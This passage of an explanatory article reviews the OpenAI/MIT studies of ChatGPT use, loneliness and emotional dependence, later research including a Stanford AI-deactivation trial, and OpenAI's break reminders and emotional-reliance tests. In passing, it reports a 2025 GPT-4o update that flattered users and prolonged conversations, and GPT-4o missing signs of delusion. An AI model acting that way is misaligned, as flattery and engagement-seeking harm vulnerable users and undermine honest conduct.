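The March version also found that people given personal prompts ended up lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but were less emotionally dependent and had less problematic use. These differences were no longer statistically significant among heavier users. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that practical conversations were associated with greater dependence among people who used ChatGPT a lot.

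These results may not need an explanation, because they also come from comparisons that hold usage time constant, and the revised version found no significant effect of the type of conversation. If the effects are real, being asked about a treasured memory might remind someone of people they miss, and someone who gets help with every small decision might come to feel unable to manage alone.

The conversations did differ between groups. Participants with personal prompts had more emotional conversations, as expected, since the prompts steered them that way. More surprisingly, Fang and colleagues found that text conversations contained more emotional content and self-disclosure than voice conversations. Phang and colleagues ran their automatic classifiers on the trial's 31,857 conversations and found that ChatGPT's own messages contained emotional cues more often in text than in either voice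 mode.

This is the opposite of the pattern on the ordinary platform, where people chose whether to talk or type. It is good evidence that people looking for emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

The engaging voice produced more emotional cues than the neutral one, as its instructions required, but users did not clearly respond with more of their own. A designer can evidently make a chatbot sound warmer without making the average user more emotional, at least within a month and among people paid to take part.

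### Does heavy use make people worse off?

Usage time was still linked to loneliness in the revised paper, and this is the result easiest to mistake for proof that ChatGPT makes people lonely. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, the paper's first author, warns against concluding that heavier use will necessarily have bad effects.

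One alternative explanation is that people who were already isolated used ChatGPT more. Participants who socialized less at the start did use it slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. The correlation between usage time and the change in socialization was stronger, at −0.217, though usage still accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time (p < 0.001).

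The regressions control for initial socialization, so the existing difference cannot be the whole explanation. But they cannot control for everything that happened during the month. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. A few extra minutes of use a day also seem unlikely to displace much of a social life. If heavy use did cause harm, it probably did so in some other way, such as by making people less inclined to call a friend.

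Loneliness and chatbot use may also each increase the other. An observational study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, described in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later, and that greater use was followed by greater isolation. A trial that lets people choose how much to use a chatbot can't separate these two effects.

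The same problem affects the findings about personality and trust. People who trusted ChatGPT more and found it more socially attractive had higher levels of dependence and problematic use. Trust may lead to dependence, but people who already depend on ChatGPT also have a reason to trust it.

Another weakness of comparing the first questionnaire with the last is regression to the mean. People with an unusually high or low score tend to score closer to the average the next time, partly because they answered the first questionnaire at an unusual moment. Phang and colleagues found this pattern in all four outcomes. For example, participants who socialized a lot at the start tended to decline. Those who socialized little tended to improve, even though they also tended to use ChatGPT more, and heavier use was associated with decline.

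In the March version, people who began with high dependence or problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. Regression to the mean does not explain this difference by itself, because it should affect both groups. But the researchers took these starting scores after a week of use, when the voice could already have affected them. A high score might reflect a week of novelty in the engaging-voice group but a more settled habit in the text group.

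### The people who dropped out

About 61% of those recruited are missing from the analysis. The remaining groups were similar in size, so no condition seems to have lost far more people than the others. But different kinds of people may have dropped out of each condition. For example, a lonely person might stay in the trial if assigned an engaging voice but drop out if assigned a formal one.

The rules for completion could also favour voice. Participants had to fill in the main surveys, avoid missing the daily survey for more than three days in a row, and hold at least ten conversations in their assigned mode. Someone who disliked the voice and typed instead could therefore be excluded. Text users had no voice mode to reject, so the voice groups may have kept a larger share of people who were content with their assigned mode. Analysing everyone assigned to each mode, including those who stopped,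 would avoid this problem, but the researchers would need final questionnaires from people who had left.

### What the researchers would do differently

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes to appear, and that people may misreport their feelings. They also think the assigned tasks and voices made the conversations less natural. They expect the trial to understate emotional use, since most people who turn to a chatbot for emotional reasons do so voluntarily. In their joint announcement, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab add that they studied only English conversations with participants in the United States, and that users of other chatbots may have different experiences.

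The trial had no group of people who did not use a chatbot, so the researchers cannot separate the effects of ChatGPT from those of a holiday, a change in the weather or answering questions about loneliness every week. They would include such a group if they ran the trial again. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a control group and found no significant overall effect of chatbot use on loneliness. A 2026 experiment instead had people stop using AI.

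They would also consider requiring participants to personalize ChatGPT or forbidding them from doing so. In this trial, some people could personalize the chatbot while others left it as it was, but they were not randomly assigned to do either. Testing personalization would bring the experiment closer to how people form a habit of confiding in a chatbot, because confiding in one that remembers last week's argument with a sister is different from confiding in one that starts afresh each day.

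## How were the well-being studies received, and what has later research found?

Many headlines about the two studies in March 2025 focused on loneliness, although the evidence linking heavy use to emotional dependence was stronger. Nolan (2025), in *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, reported for Fortune that frequent, sustained use "may be linked to higher levels of loneliness". This is accurate, but the headline suggests that ChatGPT is the cause. The link was weak, and because participants in the trial chose how long to use ChatGPT, lonelier people may have used it more.

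Other headlines went further. MIT Media Lab's press coverage page, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT*, includes Gizmodo's "Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots". The trial didn't measure sadness, and people who were lonely at the start tended to be less lonely at the end, as regression to the mean would predict whatever effect ChatGPT had. According to Vice, people who used ChatGPT too much were "Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It". The researchers used questionnaires to ask about dependence and problematic use, but they didn't diagnose addiction.

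DeepLearning.AI's *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* has the opposite message about loneliness in its subtitle, "ChatGPT may ease loneliness but increase dependence". Average loneliness did fall during the month, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused the fall. Some coverage was more careful in the text than in the title. MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* excerpts an article that includes the caveat that lonely people may just be more likely to seek out emotional bonds.

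The researchers had advised against generalizing from their results. But OpenAI and the lab caused some of the confusion themselves when they wrote in their joint announcement that practical conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence". Fang and colleagues' revised paper no longer supports this, since they found no significant effect of conversation type.

OpenAI was also studying its own product and had a stake in the results. In a news report excerpted by the technology site Slashdot, Sandhini Agarwal described the aim as helping people "to understand what their usage can mean" and informing responsible design. Outsiders could not have done the platform study and can't repeat it, because only OpenAI could link millions of private conversations to survey answers. The trial is somewhat better protected against bias, because MIT researchers helped to run it and the team registered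 its main questions in advance. OpenAI did publish findings about heavy users that were awkward for a company whose product was growing in use.

### The argument inside OpenAI

Some of the doubts came from OpenAI's own staff. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that outside testers with early access to Advanced Voice Mode thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI's system card had left open whether the remark about a last day together came from an outside tester, and this account makes that more likely.

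The safety researchers told the newspaper that the study had given them the idea of having ChatGPT suggest a break to people in very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who said that some of the researchers' colleagues objected to the study's size and thought its design lacked rigour. The company set the suggestion aside for months, until reports emerged of how severely some users had been affected.

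The colleagues' criticism of the design was fair. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show that shorter sessions would help anyone. The reminders were for people who talked to ChatGPT for hours, but the trial included hardly any of them, and even its heaviest users averaged less than half an hour a day. The complaint about size is weaker, since 981 people are enough to detect fairly modest differences between the voice and text groups. A break reminder is also easy to add and withdraw, so a company can reasonably try one with much less evidence than it would need to redesign the product. OpenAI could have tested the reminder by showing it in a random half of long sessions.

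The safety researchers were arguing with a product team that tracked how often people returned to ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone considered too eager to flatter users and prolong conversations. Users in a test had preferred the update and come back more often. After its release, users complained immediately, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had given usage figures more weight than concerns about the chatbot's manner in that case, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say that usage figures were why the break reminders stalled.

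Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that voice mode "didn't make a difference" in the trial. This is close to the revised paper, which reports no significant effect of voice, but it is a little too strong, because the trial could have missed a small effect. It does not match the March announcement, which called the effects mixed and associated voice with better well-being in brief use and worse outcomes in prolonged use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also write that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, which correctly describes a correlation.

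### Break reminders and new tests

OpenAI introduced the reminders on 4 August 2025. During long sessions, it uses a pop-up to ask users whether this is a good time for a break, which they can dismiss by choosing to keep chatting. The announcement, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), does not mention the studies with MIT. It refers to the flattering update and to cases where GPT-4o failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

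The evidence that the studies influenced OpenAI therefore comes mainly from the newspaper. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the research with MIT, the flattering update and reports of troubling conversations together helped the company see what was happening. The researchers had the idea for reminders early, but OpenAI seems to have adopted it because of the later reports. In the announcement, OpenAI gives no figures on whether people who see a reminder stop.

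In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. In a given week, another 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. A further 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure.

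These percentages are not an update to the platform study, because they are shares of users rather than conversations, cover all users rather than just voice users, and concern much more serious signs than using a pet name or saying thank you.

OpenAI also changed the model, working with more than 170 mental health experts and reducing by 65–80% the responses that fell short of its standards, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that the company added emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for its models. Emotional reliance was not among the risks for which OpenAI set a threshold when it released GPT-4o in 2024. Routine testing makes the problem harder to overlook, but it is not a threshold that would stop a release.

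OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the first results. On the emotional reliance test, where higher is better, the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976. OpenAI notes that the tests are new and that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The low August score is surprising because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* credited GPT-5 with meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The score and the claim can both be true if GPT-4o was worse, or if the new test is much harder than the earlier ones.

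Scores on such a test are based on what the model writes, whereas participants in the trial with MIT reported how they felt. A model could pass every test case while some users came to depend on it, perhaps through months of conversations that would each look harmless to a grader. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the same MIT lab tested GPT-5 in simulated mental health crises and found the model much improved but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

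By August 2026, OpenAI was running its mental health and other safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where a model reasons least before answering. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 August update* that this covers the vast majority of use. This is sensible for emotional conversations, since people who want comfort probably don't often select the slowest mode. The same update was the first to include tests designed for users under 18, whom both 2025 studies had excluded.

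### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford-led experiment that made the comparison missing from the 2025 trial. The researchers recruited 625 people in the United States who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, about three times the average in the earlier trial. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

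The one-day group served as the control. Giving it a short break, instead of none, made the two groups' experiences more alike and was meant to stop people from guessing what answers the researchers wanted or leaving because they had drawn the duller assignment. Zhao and colleagues then compared how much each group changed:

effect = (change in the 14-day group) − (change in the one-day group)

They expressed the result in standard deviations of the starting scores. The effect was −0.099 (p = 0.028), about what it would be if loneliness had fallen by 0.15 in the first group and by 0.05 in the second. This is a small effect, about enough to move someone from the middle of the group to where 54% of people are lonelier.

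People in the 14-day group also saw others in person more often (0.18) and felt they had more social support (0.10). In daily surveys they reported more social interactions. Zhao and colleagues state in their abstract that the break significantly increased time spent socializing, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The gap between the groups did grow significantly from day to day. The researchers found no significant effect on working time, emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

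Two weeks after the break ended, 442 participants answered another survey, and the difference in loneliness was −0.16. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, however, usage did not differ significantly between the groups. The benefit may have lasted because people had renewed some friendships, or because taking part in a long break changed how they described themselves.

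Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI removes small occasions for contact, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. This could explain how even modest use affects someone's social life. But only 7.7% of the written answers from the 14-day group mentioned turning to people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

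The result is fragile in some respects. Zhao and colleagues planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3, and when a study finds a much smaller effect than it was designed to detect, the estimate tends to be too large. They also changed their main statistical method after registering the study, though they report that the original method gave similar estimates. A smaller share of the control group completed the final survey (74.3%, against 85.9% of the 14-day group). If the controls who dropped out had the busiest social lives, the remaining controls would be lonelier than the full group, making the break look more helpful than it was.

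Participants also knew whether they were taking a long break, and those who completed it earned $80, while the control group earned less than $6. If the money had put participants in a generally better mood, their emotional state would probably have improved as well. It did not, which is some evidence against that explanation. OpenAI helped fund the payments through a research grant. Zhao and colleagues state that they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the grant and that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

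Zhao and colleagues could compare people who used AI with people who mostly didn't, whereas everyone in the 2025 trial used ChatGPT. They also studied established users, most of whom probably had habits that newcomers lack. Their experiment does not settle whether heavier use does more harm. The break helped people with older accounts more, but it helped people who used ChatGPT for longer each day no more than it helped others, which is some evidence against the idea that more daily use causes loneliness.

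The experiment also provides little evidence about people who rely on ChatGPT emotionally. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have put off anyone who felt unable to do without it. And giving up an assistant is not simply the reverse of starting to use one, since a break can prompt someone to phone a friend even if starting to use ChatGPT never stopped them from doing so.

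### Comfort, attachment or addiction

Short experiments with companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or partners, suggest the opposite. Moen (2026) writes in *do ai companions make loneliness worse* that a single session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. This account comes from the maker of a well-being app, but journals have published similar results. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by De Freitas and colleagues titled *AI companions reduce loneliness*. A chatbot may comfort someone for an evening but replace calls to friends over a year, and an hour-long experiment can't detect that second effect.

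Longer studies mostly find a relationship in both directions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues, in which chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, and loneliness with more chatbot use. Zhao and colleagues note two longitudinal studies, by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, that found limited evidence of change in psychological well-being over similar periods. These results are consistent with Zhao's experiment, which found no effect on general well-being, and suggest that any harm is narrower than much of the 2025 coverage implied.

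Researchers disagree more openly about whether to call strong involvement with a chatbot an addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in Addictive Behaviors Reports by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and others. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the evidence did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to that figure in distress, gets enough security from the figure to explore the world, and suffers when they are separated. Liking a chatbot or using it often does not meet that standard. Addiction requires something different, such as losing control, neglecting other parts of life or continuing despite harm.

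By these definitions, the trial with MIT measured less than the word "addicted" implies. Its dependence questionnaire covers need and distress at separation, which are only part of attachment. Its problematic use questionnaire does include loss of control, but a slightly higher average score among heavy users does not show that any of them had a disorder. Such results are hard to interpret. For example, in one survey in the review, 90% of students who used the companion app Replika said they were lonely, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the app helps lonely people or keeps them lonely.

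Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia studied discussions on Reddit and reached a different conclusion. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot* (2026) reports that they found people whose addictive patterns of use affected their daily lives, and that they argue chatbot design may be partly to blame. Online forums are a good place to find rare cases, which a sample of a thousand volunteers might miss. But they can't show how common such cases are, because people who use a chatbot without trouble have little reason to post about it. So a few people may be in serious difficulty, even though Impram and Szabo are right that the published studies have not established a disorder.

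Better measurement would help to settle this. Some researchers borrow questionnaires about smartphones or social media, while others write their own, and some of these questionnaires may not distinguish emotional dependence on a chatbot from reliance on it for work. Yan's *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) examined 22 empirical studies of engagement with and dependence on conversational AI, and judged that 16 offered weaker evidence and six moderate evidence. Yan made these judgements alone, and neither Yan nor Impram's team kept complete records of their literature searches, so another researcher repeating either search might find different studies.
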